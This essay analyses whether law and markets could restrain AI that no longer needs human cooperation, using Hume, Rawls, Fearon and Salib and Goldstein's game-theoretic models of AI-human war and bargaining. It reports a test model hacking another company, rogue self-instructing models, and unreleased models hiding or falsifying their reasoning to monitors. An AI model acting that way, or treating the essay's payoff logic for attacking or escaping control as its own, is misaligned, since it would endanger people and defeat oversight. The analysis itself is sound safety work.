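# Whether law and markets would still restrain AI that no longer needs human cooperation

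## The claim and the terms it uses

Law and markets restrain people and companies partly by penalizing misconduct. A firm that cheats a supplier may lose a lawsuit and then struggle to find anyone willing to supply it. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether such pressures would still work on AI systems far more capable than people. If so, people could live alongside those systems without first settling what the systems should value, as they do with neighbours whose politics they dislike. If not, law and markets protect people from AI only while it is too weak to ignore them or still has a use for something people have.

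The economist Robin Hanson defended the more hopeful view in 2009. He argued that people should care more about whether powerful robots obey a law they share with humans than about what the robots value. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. They write that humans "won't have the leverage to enforce property rights" in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the book's online supplement. They allow that several AIs might keep something like property law among themselves, but see no reason why it would cover people, who by then could neither threaten the AIs nor offer them much in trade. Both sides can therefore accept that some law might survive among very capable machines, but they differ over whether an AI would still lose anything by ignoring human claims.

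### The argument in four steps

Set out as premises, the pessimistic claim runs as follows:

1. Law and markets discipline an agent by making a breach of the rules cost more than it gains.
2. Those costs come from the other side's power to retaliate and from the loss of its cooperation.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could escape both.
4. What then restrains the AI is its own values, or other AIs.

*Institutional discipline* means the pressure that law, courts, contracts, markets and reputation put on an agent's conduct, whatever the agent wants. For example, it makes a dishonest shopkeeper give correct change, which an honest one would do with nobody watching. The argument is only about cases like the dishonest shopkeeper's, and it does not assume that fear of loss explains all, or even most, law-abiding behaviour.

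Suppose a factory would save $1 million by dumping its waste in a river. Owners who care only about money will still pay for proper disposal if they expect fines and lost customers to cost them more than $1 million. The fines are a form of retaliation, while customers who leave are withdrawing their cooperation, which they can do without force.

Retaliation often comes from someone other than the victim, which is called third-party enforcement. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, describe law as a strong default that coordinates millions of people around shared expectations. Lawyers, judges, police and even soldiers ordinarily enforce it, and anyone who deviates alone risks a penalty, so law has some force of its own. Salib and Goldstein want more law for AI, but they also deny that law is "omnipotent". They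 say it cannot hold every arrangement in place regardless of what each side stands to gain by breaking it.

Under two conditions, a side that commits a breach stands to lose a lot. *Rough parity* is a balance of power in which neither side can overpower the other without heavy losses or serious risk. The sides need not be equally strong, since a weaker side that can burn its own crops as it retreats may make conquest not worth attempting. *Mutual dependence* is a relation in which each side loses something it values if the other stops cooperating.

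Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely capable to escape the restraints of both law and markets. To have nothing to fear from retaliation, it would need weapons that require almost no resources, devastate people while leaving the world's resources intact, and work too fast for the losing side to destroy those resources out of spite. To have nothing to gain from trade, it would need so much time, computing power and energy that giving people even its most menial tasks would save it nothing. They add that trade could also stop being worthwhile for an AI without such abilities. For instance, an AI short of energy might not want to spare the energy people need to live.

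The article is inconsistent about whether an AI must meet both conditions before it becomes a danger, since in one passage either is enough and in another both are required. Requiring both fits the argument better, because an AI that could easily defeat people but still needed their work would have a reason to keep them alive. But it is less clear whether it would have a reason to honour its contracts with them, because a strong enough party can sometimes compel work instead of paying for it.

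AI would stop depending on people entirely only if it became *self-sufficient*, meaning that it could run, repair and extend its own hardware, power supply and supply chain without human work. No such AI exists yet. If one did, and people no longer had an acceptable chance of defeating it, their safety would depend on what it cared about and what other AIs would do to it. An AI that cared about people might treat them well even without courts. Rival AIs of similar strength might punish an AI that broke the rules, but this would protect people only if the rivals had some reason to treat wronging humans as a violation.

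### How law and markets reach AI today

Salib and Goldstein explain that an AI system, however capable, is currently its owner's property and has no legal rights or duties. The owner may prompt, copy, modify, restrict or destroy it, and the state will back the owner against anyone who interferes. The law therefore acts on an AI indirectly, when a court threatens the owner and the owner retrains the system or switches it off.

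The threats can be serious. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law in October 2026 that restricts how companion chatbots behave with children, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). New York's attorney general can sue developers that violate it, and the penalties can include damages, the shutdown of the chatbot and the destruction of data. In the same month, at least eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under their consumer protection laws. Most of the allegations concern harm to children and misleading statements about safety, but the states also accuse the company of giving life to rogue models that hacked other companies and wrote themselves new instructions, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The suits seek civil penalties, damages and orders changing how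 ChatGPT operates. Some also ask for limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). No court has yet decided these claims, but all of them are against a company that has money to lose.

A court could deal with an AI directly only if the AI had legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and bear duties. Corporations have it, which is why they can own property, sign contracts and be held liable for harm. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on state efforts to rule out personhood for AI, counts twelve US states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI personhood, declare it non-conscious or include related provisions. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Utah's forbids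 government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) records it as enacted in May 2024.

Ohio's more detailed proposal, as introduced, would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, and would require developers, manufacturers and owners to put safety first in design (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). More recently, a Kentucky legislator proposed a law that would prevent anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

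Keeping people answerable for their machines is an understandable aim, but it leaves a court with nothing to take from the machine itself. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI without property or contracts has nothing to lose. They also argue that an AI whose goals conflict with its owner's already expects to be shut down or reprogrammed, so a further threat hardly deters it. They would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, partly so that AIs would have something to lose. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* takes no firm position on personhood, but mentions the worry that AI systems could use it to accumulate resources legally.

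Market pressure also reaches an AI mostly through its owner. An AI company buys chips and electricity with money from customers and investors, and any of these suppliers, customers or investors can take their business elsewhere. The AI depends more directly on the suppliers, whatever its legal status, because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, copies of an AI can work only if there is hardware to run them and electricity to power it.

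All of this works only if the owner can control the system. A large fine gives a company a strong reason to control its AI, but not the technical means to do so.

### Open breach, rewriting and bypass

A *lapse* is the end of institutional discipline. It can happen in three ways, and only one of them involves breaking a rule.

- Open breach is breaking the rules: an AI system hacks into a company's computers and takes what it wants.
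- Rewriting is changing the rules: in a thought experiment from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, people live in a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and before long the city has different laws.
- Bypass is moving what matters out of the rules' reach: AIs settle their dealings by inspecting one another's minds, while human courts stay open and decide nothing of importance to them.

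Discipline has lapsed when a model, or its owner, can repeatedly do things like break into another company and expect no loss from them, so a single breach is not a lapse. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). But by October state prosecutors were in court over rogue models, with OpenAI as the defendant, so someone still stood to lose, whatever the suits achieve.

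Rewriting and bypass are harder to notice because both can happen while everyone obeys the law. They also make the number of prosecutions or broken contracts a poor measure of whether law still restrains AI. Both numbers could be low because AI systems behave well, or because the rules no longer affect anything relevant to their goals.

### Who might stop needing people

The phrase "AI that no longer needs human cooperation" covers two different kinds of actor. One is an AI system with its own goals that people can no longer stop and that works without their help. The other is a company or government whose AI does exactly as it is told, and whose leaders no longer depend on the employees, suppliers and officials who could once have refused to cooperate.

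Better control of AI helps with the first actor and may strengthen the second, because a perfectly obedient system will not turn on its owner but will carry out whatever the owner orders. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that if two hostile groups each aligned an AI to their own narrow interests, the AIs would be in conflict because the groups were. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its owner wants would not resolve the groups' conflict.

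The law also starts with more power over a company than over a government. A company is a legal person with assets that a court can seize, so it would have to become more powerful than a state before it could ignore that state's law. A government already commands the police and the army. Its own law restrains it only so far as officials, soldiers and citizens can hold it to account, and obedient AI could replace many of them.

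### Where things stand in late 2026

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by how they would fare in a conflict with humanity. *Low-power* AI is AI that humans can reliably control, no matter how far its interests conflict with theirs. *High-power* AI could reliably overpower humanity. *Moderate-power* AI falls between the two. Conflict with humans is risky for it because it might evade or end human control but might also lose everything in the attempt. Salib and Goldstein expect moderate-power systems to have roughly human ability, within a wide margin. However, the classes do not depend on intelligence alone. A system much more intelligent than any person could still be moderate-power if it would lose a lot in a fight or if it gained enough from trade.

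They put today's systems in the low-power class. Their example is GPT-4, which its owner could turn off instantly if it misbehaved. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the strongest models of late 2026 are harder to place in that class. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that the two companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders believe the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted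 safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back.

This testimony comes from unnamed people and concerns tests that outsiders cannot inspect. Failing to contain a model in a test is also different from being unable to switch it off. Still, reliable control defines the low-power class, and these sources say it is missing. If they are right, some unreleased models may already be at the border of the moderate-power class. That would not make them high-power. Mills also reported that the internal models had yet to surpass human intellect in virtually every field. The models still run on chips that people manufacture, in data centres that people build and supply with electricity.

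## Hume's two conditions for justice: power to resist and mutual need

The idea that people keep rules with one another because they can hurt each other and need each other is much older than the debate about AI. David Hume examined these two reasons separately, through two thought experiments in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume mostly uses "justice" to mean respect for property, although Cruise (2020) argues in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice* that it also includes keeping promises and obeying the law.

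Hume thinks justice exists only because it is useful. To show this, he changes one circumstance at a time and asks whether rules of property would still do any good. Nobody divides up the air, because there is enough for everyone. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever will save them, no matter who owned it. A decent man who falls among ruffians arms himself with the nearest sword without asking whose it is. The two thought experiments follow these cases and concern the people whom the rules would protect.

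### Creatures who cannot resist and beings who need nobody

In the first thought experiment, rational creatures live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they can never resist or, however badly provoked, make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment". Hume concludes that humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment under what he calls the laws of humanity, but would not owe them justice. The creatures would keep their possessions only as long as humans let them and would have to hand over anything humans wanted, with only human compassion to protect them.

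These creatures may still be useful, since they take orders and have things that humans want. But they have no way to punish a master who mistreats them.

The second thought experiment removes people's need for one another without making anyone weaker than anyone else. In it, each human being can survive and even reproduce entirely alone, has no dealings with others and loves only himself. Hume thinks such a being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation, because holding back for the sake of others would get him nothing.

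One condition can therefore hold without the other. A master may depend on slaves who cannot resist him, while two equally strong hermits may not need each other. Hume treats the loss of either condition as enough to end justice. This bears on whether an AI would have to escape both, which Salib and Goldstein leave unsettled. Hume's argument about power is persuasive as far as it goes, since creatures who are useful but helpless have no secure rights.

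His case about need is weaker. Two hermits who could kill each other would gain from a pact not to, even if they had nothing to trade. Hume avoids this problem by supposing that they have no dealings and that forbearance serves no purpose. If they shared an island, fear alone could give them a reason to keep at least that pact. An AI that wanted nothing from people but could still lose a war against them would be in a similar position.

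Hume adds that justice covers more people as more people deal with one another. A family needs rules among its members, and several families that join into one society need rules that cover all of them. Those rules apply only within that society until it begins to deal with other societies for mutual advantage. Hume does not discuss what happens to members of a society when the others no longer gain from dealing with them.

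### Animals, American Indians and women

Hume gives three examples of unequal power, but only animals fit the thought experiment neatly. He says humans plainly stand in this relation to animals, though he leaves open how far animals can reason.

His second example is the European treatment of American Indians. Hume writes that the Europeans' great superiority "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same position towards the Indians as towards animals, and that the Europeans then threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that the Indians were never as helpless as the creatures in the story. If so, a stronger party may stop keeping the rules once it believes it has nothing to fear, even if it is wrong. The history of treaties in North America is a closer test of this than Hume's single sentence. The example also counts against relying on compassion,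 which by Hume's account the Europeans abandoned along with justice.

Hume's third example is women, who do gain some protection despite being weaker. In many nations, he says, men have reduced women to something like slavery and denied them property. Men, when united, have enough bodily force to keep this up everywhere, yet women are "commonly able to break the confederacy" by persuasion and charm, and so come to share the rights of society. This is too optimistic, since in Hume's own Britain a wife's money generally became her husband's, but the mechanism he describes is real. The men in his account remain as strong as before but lose their unity because individual men want the goodwill of individual women. A weaker group can gain some protection this way without becoming stronger, if members of the stronger group want something from it and do not unite against it.

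### Rough equality in Hobbes, Rawls and Gauthier

A century before Hume, Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that no human being is strong enough to be safe from the rest. The weakest can kill the strongest, either by secretly plotting or by joining with others who face the same danger. Hobbes thought this equality leads to conflict before it does any good, because it gives everyone hope of getting what they want. People who want the same thing fight over it, and even those who would rather live quietly attack first for safety.

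For Hobbes, therefore, equality of power does not produce justice by itself. People also need a common power that punishes those who break their agreements, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Without that power there is no law, so nothing is unjust. Hobbes gives no number for how large a group must be to keep its members secure, because the answer depends on the enemy. The group is large enough when the enemy's advantage is not obvious enough to tempt him to attack, which is close to what rough parity means.

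The philosopher John Rawls included both of Hume's conditions among the background conditions for his theory of fair institutions. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) imagines people whose needs are similar or complementary enough for cooperation to be fruitful, and who are equal enough in power that normally none can dominate the others. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) calls such conditions the circumstances of justice and says that his account of them largely follows Hume's. They include moderate scarcity, conflicting plans of life, and powers similar enough that nobody "can dominate the rest". Without them, he writes, there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage if nobody were ever in danger.

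Rawls holds that questions of justice normally arise between rough equals, but he does not let power decide the answers. He discusses an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who used game theory to divide evenings of playing time between two musicians, Matthew and Luke. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both play at once than neither play. Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thinks this is clearly wrong, and denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice at all. In his own theory, people choose principles without knowing how strong or talented they are, so nobody can use strength to bargain for a better deal.

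The philosopher David Gauthier kept the idea of bargaining in his account of morality. *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979) starts from Rawls's remark that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice, the study of how to pick the best means to one's ends. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that rational people would pass up some chances of gain and keep to terms close to those they would have reached by bargaining, and that morality is roughly this policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the bargain as a thought experiment about what reason requires among rational people when agreement is possible and beneficial.

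The last condition matters most when one side is far stronger. If the stronger side would do better by taking what it wants than under any agreement, agreement does not benefit it, and this kind of theory gives it no reason to hold back. Gauthier expects rational people to refuse to cooperate with anyone who tries to exploit them, but that refusal penalizes only an exploiter who wants their cooperation.

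### What the strong owe and what they will do

Hume's story about the weak creatures supports the moral claim that the strong owe the weak no justice, and so do them no injustice by taking their property. It also supports a prediction that rules the strong make for their own benefit will not reliably protect the weak. Hume's wording contains both. He is talking about obligation when he says that humans would be under no restraint of justice towards the creatures. He is talking about which rules people would adopt when he says that such restraints, being useless, would never find a place in so unequal a relationship.

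Hume's moral claim and his prediction go together because he thinks obligations of justice arise from useful conventions. If no convention would protect the creatures, they have no claim of justice. Someone who thinks rights exist whether or not anyone finds them useful can reject the moral claim and still accept the prediction.

In *Hume on Resentment*, Annette Baier (1980) argues for a reading close to the prediction. She points out that Hume seems to assume that rules will not cover anyone who had no part in making them. Her counterexample is children, who do not make laws but can be given rights and benefits by the laws adults agree on. The most charitable reading, she suggests, is that conventions that serve the stronger group "cannot be depended on" to govern how its members treat the weaker one. The weaker group may gain some protection, but it is at the mercy of the stronger and may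 be unable to change that.

Baier also thinks the passage is really about women. Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* did not mention equality of power as a condition of justice, but it had a chapter on the extra duties of chastity and modesty that society imposed on women. He would naturally wonder afterwards whether women had helped make those conventions or men had made them alone. On this view, the helpless creatures represent people who live under rules that others wrote.

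Baier reads Hume generously. Hume says that the creatures could not possess any right or property, which is stronger than saying that they could not count on it. But the weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is enough for the pessimistic argument about AI. Baier's example of children also shows where exceptions are likely. Parents help make the rules and care what happens to their children, and most children become adults who can enforce their own rights, so someone with power has a reason to include them. People could hope for the same from AI if some powerful AI, or some group that controlled one, had a comparable reason to include people.

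### Equal power or interdependence

Scholars disagree about what kind of equality Hume requires. The usual reading is that he requires rough equality of power. Cruise argues that the equality he requires is interdependence, and notes that Gerald Postema reads Hume the same way.

Cruise argues first from Hume's method. Hume tests scarcity by imagining first too much and then too little, and he tests benevolence in the same way, so one would expect the last condition to have two extremes as well. The self-sufficient beings are completely independent of one another, so the weak creatures ought to represent complete dependence, a relation in which only one side can gain. Cruise's second argument is that the condition cannot be equality of strength, because Hume puts animals in the same class as the weak creatures, and many animals are stronger than people. In his view, animals lack the ability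 to communicate, to coordinate and to hold others to account when they break a shared rule.

Power still matters in both arguments. Hume's creatures are inferior in "strength, both of body and mind", and people can fence in a bull despite its muscles. The humans also seem to gain from the relationship, since they get the creatures' obedience and anything else they covet. Being able to hold others to account is also a kind of power. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reports a reading by Simon Hope that brings the two sides closer together by suggesting that rough equality of power draws attention to how much human agents depend on one another.

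A group that can neither resist nor offer anything falls outside justice on either reading. The readings differ on a group that is useful but cannot resist. If justice depends on mutual need, the strong may owe such a group justice because they need its work, though they might still force it to work instead of paying it.

### The objection that justice protects the weak

Many philosophers find Hume's position repugnant. Cruise cites Brian Barry, Martha Nussbaum and others who object that one of the main purposes of justice is to protect weak people from strong ones, so great inequality makes justice more urgent. Nussbaum argues that Hume's criteria exclude animals, women and people with physical or mental disabilities, according to Zagorac. Allen Buchanan worries that if only contributors have claims of justice, others might use people who cannot contribute as subjects in experiments on pain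 or bullet design.

Hume's defenders reply that he never permits this, because the laws of humanity still require gentle treatment. Cruise argues that these duties can be strict even though they are not duties of justice. This answers the charge that the strong may treat the weak however they like, but not the complaint that the weak have no right to what they receive. Zagorac doubts that these duties protect the weak well enough in practice, because people can sympathize with almost anyone but mostly help those close to them. Hume himself noticed that power weakens compassion. In a 1752 essay, quoted in class notes from Pomona College, he remarks on the "little humanity" of people brought up from infancy to command slaves.

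The objection is a good one against the moral claim, but it does not weaken the prediction. Barry points out that humans would be the weak creatures if they met a species with far more advanced technology. On the moral reading of Hume, the newcomers would commit no injustice by taking everything people owned. Most people would reject that conclusion, but even if they were right, the newcomers could still take everything.

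Hume's prediction is also limited to two extreme cases, creatures that could never make their resentment felt and solitary beings that needed nothing from others. He does not say how small the risk of retaliation or the gain from cooperation would have to become before a stronger party stopped keeping the rules.

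## When keeping the rules pays more than taking

In most real relationships, unlike in Hume's two thought experiments, the weaker side can do some damage and has something to offer. The stronger side therefore has to weigh what it would gain by taking against what it would lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to compare the two.

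### The comparison as an inequality

A party does at least as well by keeping the rules as by breaking them if

v/(1 − d) + s + h ≥ pW − c

The left side is what the party would lose by breaking the rules, and the right side is what it could expect to gain by force.

- v is the party's gain per round from dealing with the other side, such as a year's profit from trade.
- d is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain in the next round counts today.
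- s is the punishment the party expects from third parties, such as courts or other states.
- h is the party's own reluctance to break the rules, measured by how much it would give up to avoid doing so.
- p is its chance of winning a fight.
- W is the prize, meaning everything the winner would gain.
- c is what the fight would cost the party, including any damage it suffers.

The fraction v/(1 − d) is the value today of dealing with the other side forever. If d is 0.9 and each round brings a gain of 1, this round's gain is worth 1 today, the next round's is worth 0.9, the one after that is worth 0.81, and so on. These values add up to 1/(1 − 0.9), which is 10.

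Mutual dependence makes v large, while rough parity keeps p low or c high. Pessimists about AI claim that v and s will fall towards zero while p rises towards 1 and c shrinks. Only h, the AI's own reluctance, would then restrain it.

The inequality is simplified for exposition. It assumes that each side acts as a single decision-maker, that v never changes, and that the other side will also keep the rules, but any of these assumptions can fail.

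Suppose a kingdom with a discount factor of 0.9 trades with its neighbour, whose land and goods would be worth 100 to it. It expects other states to punish an attack with a loss of 5, and it has no scruples, so h is 0.

| Situation | v | p | c | Value of keeping the rules | Value of taking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some trade, even odds | 3 | 0.5 | 25 | 35 | 25 | Keep |
| No trade, even odds | 0 | 0.5 | 25 | 5 | 25 | Take |
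| Some trade, kingdom far stronger | 3 | 0.9 | 5 | 35 | 85 | Take |
| No trade, ruinous war | 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 0 | Keep |
| Very valuable trade, kingdom far stronger | 10 | 0.9 | 5 | 105 | 85 | Keep |

A kingdom that gains nothing from its neighbour still keeps the peace if war would ruin it, and a much stronger kingdom keeps the peace if trade is valuable enough. The damage from conflict and the gains from trade could restrain an AI in the same way. An AI may become dangerous after escaping only one of these restraints, depending on how much of the other remains.

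However, v counts only gains that the party would lose by fighting. If a conqueror could force the losers to keep working, the value of their work counts toward W and is a reason to attack.

### Attack or ignore

Salib and Goldstein begin with a game between humanity and AI in which the two don't trade. Each player can either attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, which for humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row player's payoff.

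| | Other side attacks | Other side ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Ignore | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side ignores it, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

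Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the exact numbers are arbitrary, but the order of the payoffs matters. It reflects their assumptions that attackers have the advantage over defenders and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. It also depends on neither side being too strong. In Filan's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a podcast interview, Salib agrees that an AI with little to fear from people faces no dilemma. Such an AI would prefer even a war in which both sides attacked to being left alone.

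A contract in which both sides promise not to attack might not be enforceable. If one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to hear the case and nobody left to bring it.

Another possible remedy is for humans to promise AI better treatment while still making it work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a ban on the worst treatment raises an obedient AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the human payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then obeys, because fighting would get it only 1,000. This works only if the total payoff is large enough to give the AI more than 1,000 and leave humans with more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. If the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would meet both conditions.

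Repeated meetings do not solve the problem by themselves, either. People often cooperate in repeated games because a cheat can expect punishment in the next round. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. The prospect of many future meetings does not make a truce between them safe, because a dead gunslinger cannot punish the one who shot him.

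### Trade that outweighs an attack

Repetition can help if both sides gain from every exchange. Salib and Goldstein model this with an ordinary sale that leaves buyer and seller with 3 each. Without an enforceable contract, either could cheat and get 5 while the other got nothing. Knowing this, they do not trade, and each stays at 1. If a court can make a cheat pay damages and costs, cheating brings only 2, so both keep the bargain. A court can enforce a contract this small because the court will still exist after a breach.

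They then combine the two games. In each round, both sides can trade, which earns them 3 each and lets them play again. Or one side can attack, which earns it 5,000 if the other is still trading and ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, trade has earned each side 5,001, slightly more than the attack. (Strictly, only 2 of the 3 is a gain from dealing, since each side would have had 1 anyway, but Salib and Goldstein count all 3.)

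However, the gains from trade have to lie in the future to deter an attack. In the model, an attacker's total is 5,000 no matter when it attacks, so it loses everything it earned by trading earlier. The article's appendix has a shorter game with the same feature. Trade earns each side 4 a round, a surprise attack earns 10, and both sides trade for all three rounds because that earns them 12. But if an attacker could keep its earlier earnings, it would have 8 after two rounds and could get 10 more by attacking in the third, for a total of 18. There is usually no reason why an attacker should lose its past profits, and if it keeps them, past trade gives it no reason for restraint.

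If both sides know which round is the last, each would attack in that round, because there would be no later trade to lose. Expecting this, each side would rather attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. Salib and Goldstein accept in a footnote that cooperation depends on having no fixed number of rounds, which is hard to reconcile with their three-round example. They think an open-ended game is realistic because human work may stay useful to AI for a very long time. If an AI instead expected to need nothing from people after a certain date, both it and they could behave differently well before then.

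### How patient the parties must be

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model and say in another footnote that adding it would generally just mean more rounds before cooperation wins. This is true only if the parties are very patient. With a discount factor of d, endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3/(1 − d) today, which reaches 5,000 only if d is at least 0.9994.

| Discount factor per round | Value today of endless trade | Rounds before trade is worth more than 5,000 |
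|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | unlimited | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | never |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | never |

At a discount factor of 0.999, a party cares almost as much about the next round as about this one, yet no number of rounds would make trade worth more than an attack. The discount factor also has to account for the risk that trade will stop for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster. Even for a perfectly patient party, trade is worth more than an attack only if this risk is below about 1 in 1,667 per round.

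The threshold is harder to meet when rounds are longer, because the prize is then worth more years of trade. If rounds are daily, the prize equals about four and a half years of trade. A discount factor of 0.9994 per round compounds to about 0.80 over a year, so a party that values next year's gains at about four fifths of today's would still prefer trade. If rounds are monthly, the prize equals about 139 years of trade. The factor compounds to about 0.993 over a year, so a party that discounts next year's gains by 1% would attack.

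Salib and Goldstein do not say how long a round lasts, and their numbers are only illustrative. They expect AI contract rights to make many billions of agreements possible, so the yearly gains from trade might be very large. But an AI that attacked would also gain a lot, since it would take whatever human resources survived. Their argument works if an AI expects its yearly gains from trade to be large enough relative to what it would seize, but the figure of 1,667 is not evidence that it would expect this.

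Even a patient party has reason to attack if it expects the other side to attack. Once future trade is worth more than 5,000, the combined game is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or attack. A party that trades while the other side attacks gets nothing, so when trade is worth 5,001, it should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other side will too. It needs to be only 50% sure if trade is worth 6,000, and about 17% sure if trade is worth 10,000.

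Salib and Goldstein are fairly optimistic because they expect the gains from trade to be far greater than those from conflict. They also think law could help each side predict what the other will do. Fearon finds it farfetched that two states whose only problem was coordination would fail to solve a stag hunt, since they could talk to each other.

### Worse terms without a fight

A stronger party can also demand better terms by threatening to attack. How much it can demand depends on each side's *outside option*, which is what that side can get without a deal, including by taking what it wants. Neither side has reason to accept less than that.

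Salib and Goldstein give an example in which humans and AI have even odds of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, half of what would remain, so neither has reason to accept less in a peaceful deal. Because peace preserves the other 20%, any division that gives each side between 40% and 60% is at least as good for both as fighting.

Now suppose that the AI's odds rise to 95% and that the war would destroy only 2%.

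| | AI can insist on | Humans can insist on | Left to bargain over | Most humans can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, 20% destroyed | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 95% odds for AI, 2% destroyed | 93.1% | 4.9% | 2% | 6.9% |

Some peaceful division still suits both sides better than war, but humans get at most 6.9%. The AI can get this division without attacking anyone or breaking a contract. It can ask for new terms, and people have reason to agree because fighting would leave them with less.

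A small share can still be worth a lot if the economy grows enough. If trade with AI made the economy 20 times larger, 6.9% of it would be worth more than the entire old economy. In this example, the economy would have to grow about sixfold for a 6.9% share to be worth as much as 40% was before. But the share comes from people's power to do damage, and it could shrink again if that power declined.

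In these calculations, both sides agree about the odds. If each believed it had an 80% chance of winning a war that destroyed 20% of what was at stake, each would insist on at least 64%, and no division could satisfy both. Fearon describes a similar disagreement before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, who had no reason to believe its boasts and might have used any details of its plans against it. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects such failures to be especially likely between AI and humans, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

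### The commitment problem

Even when both sides know the odds of winning a war, peace can fail if those odds are about to change. A *commitment problem* arises when a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now to keep a bargain. Fearon uses it to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks while it still has a good chance of winning. In his account, such a state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, even if it expects no attack.

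Suppose humans and AI divide a pie of size 1 in each of ten rounds. In the first round, they have even odds in a war that would destroy 20% of that pie and of every later one. From the second round on, the AI has 95% odds and a war would destroy only 2%. If humans fight at once, they can expect 40% of each pie, or 4 pies in total. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the entire first pie and 6.9% of each of the other nine, or about 1.6 pies. So they do better by fighting, which can mean shutting the AI down.

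Both sides would do better if the AI gave humans half of every pie, because each would get 5 instead of the 4 it could expect from war. The AI might sincerely want to offer this split, but after the first round it could demand 93.1% of each pie, and humans would have no way to hold it to its promise.

The number of rounds also matters. With only two rounds, humans could expect 0.8 from fighting and up to about 1.07 from peace, because the first pie would make up for losing most of the second. With three rounds, fighting is already slightly better, at 1.2 against about 1.14.

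In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown, which is that one side's power grows by more than the bargaining surplus from one round to the next. He measures a side's power by what it could secure for itself by fighting. The bargaining surplus is what remains of the total after subtracting what each side could secure that way.

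In the ten-round example, the AI could secure 4 by fighting in the first round and about 8.4 by waiting until the second, so its power grows by about 4.4. Each side could secure 4 out of 10, which leaves a surplus of only 2. In the two-round example, the AI's power grows by about 0.13 and the surplus is 0.4. Peace is possible in that example because humans can take enough in the first round to make up for what they will lose in the second.

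Powell shows that the same condition covers several seemingly different causes of war. One is the advantage of striking first, because a side that holds back strengthens its rival by giving it the chance to strike first. Another is a dispute over a source of power, such as a mountain pass, because giving it up makes the rival stronger and able to demand more. Computing power could work the same way, since an AI that bought it from people might use it to improve its own abilities.

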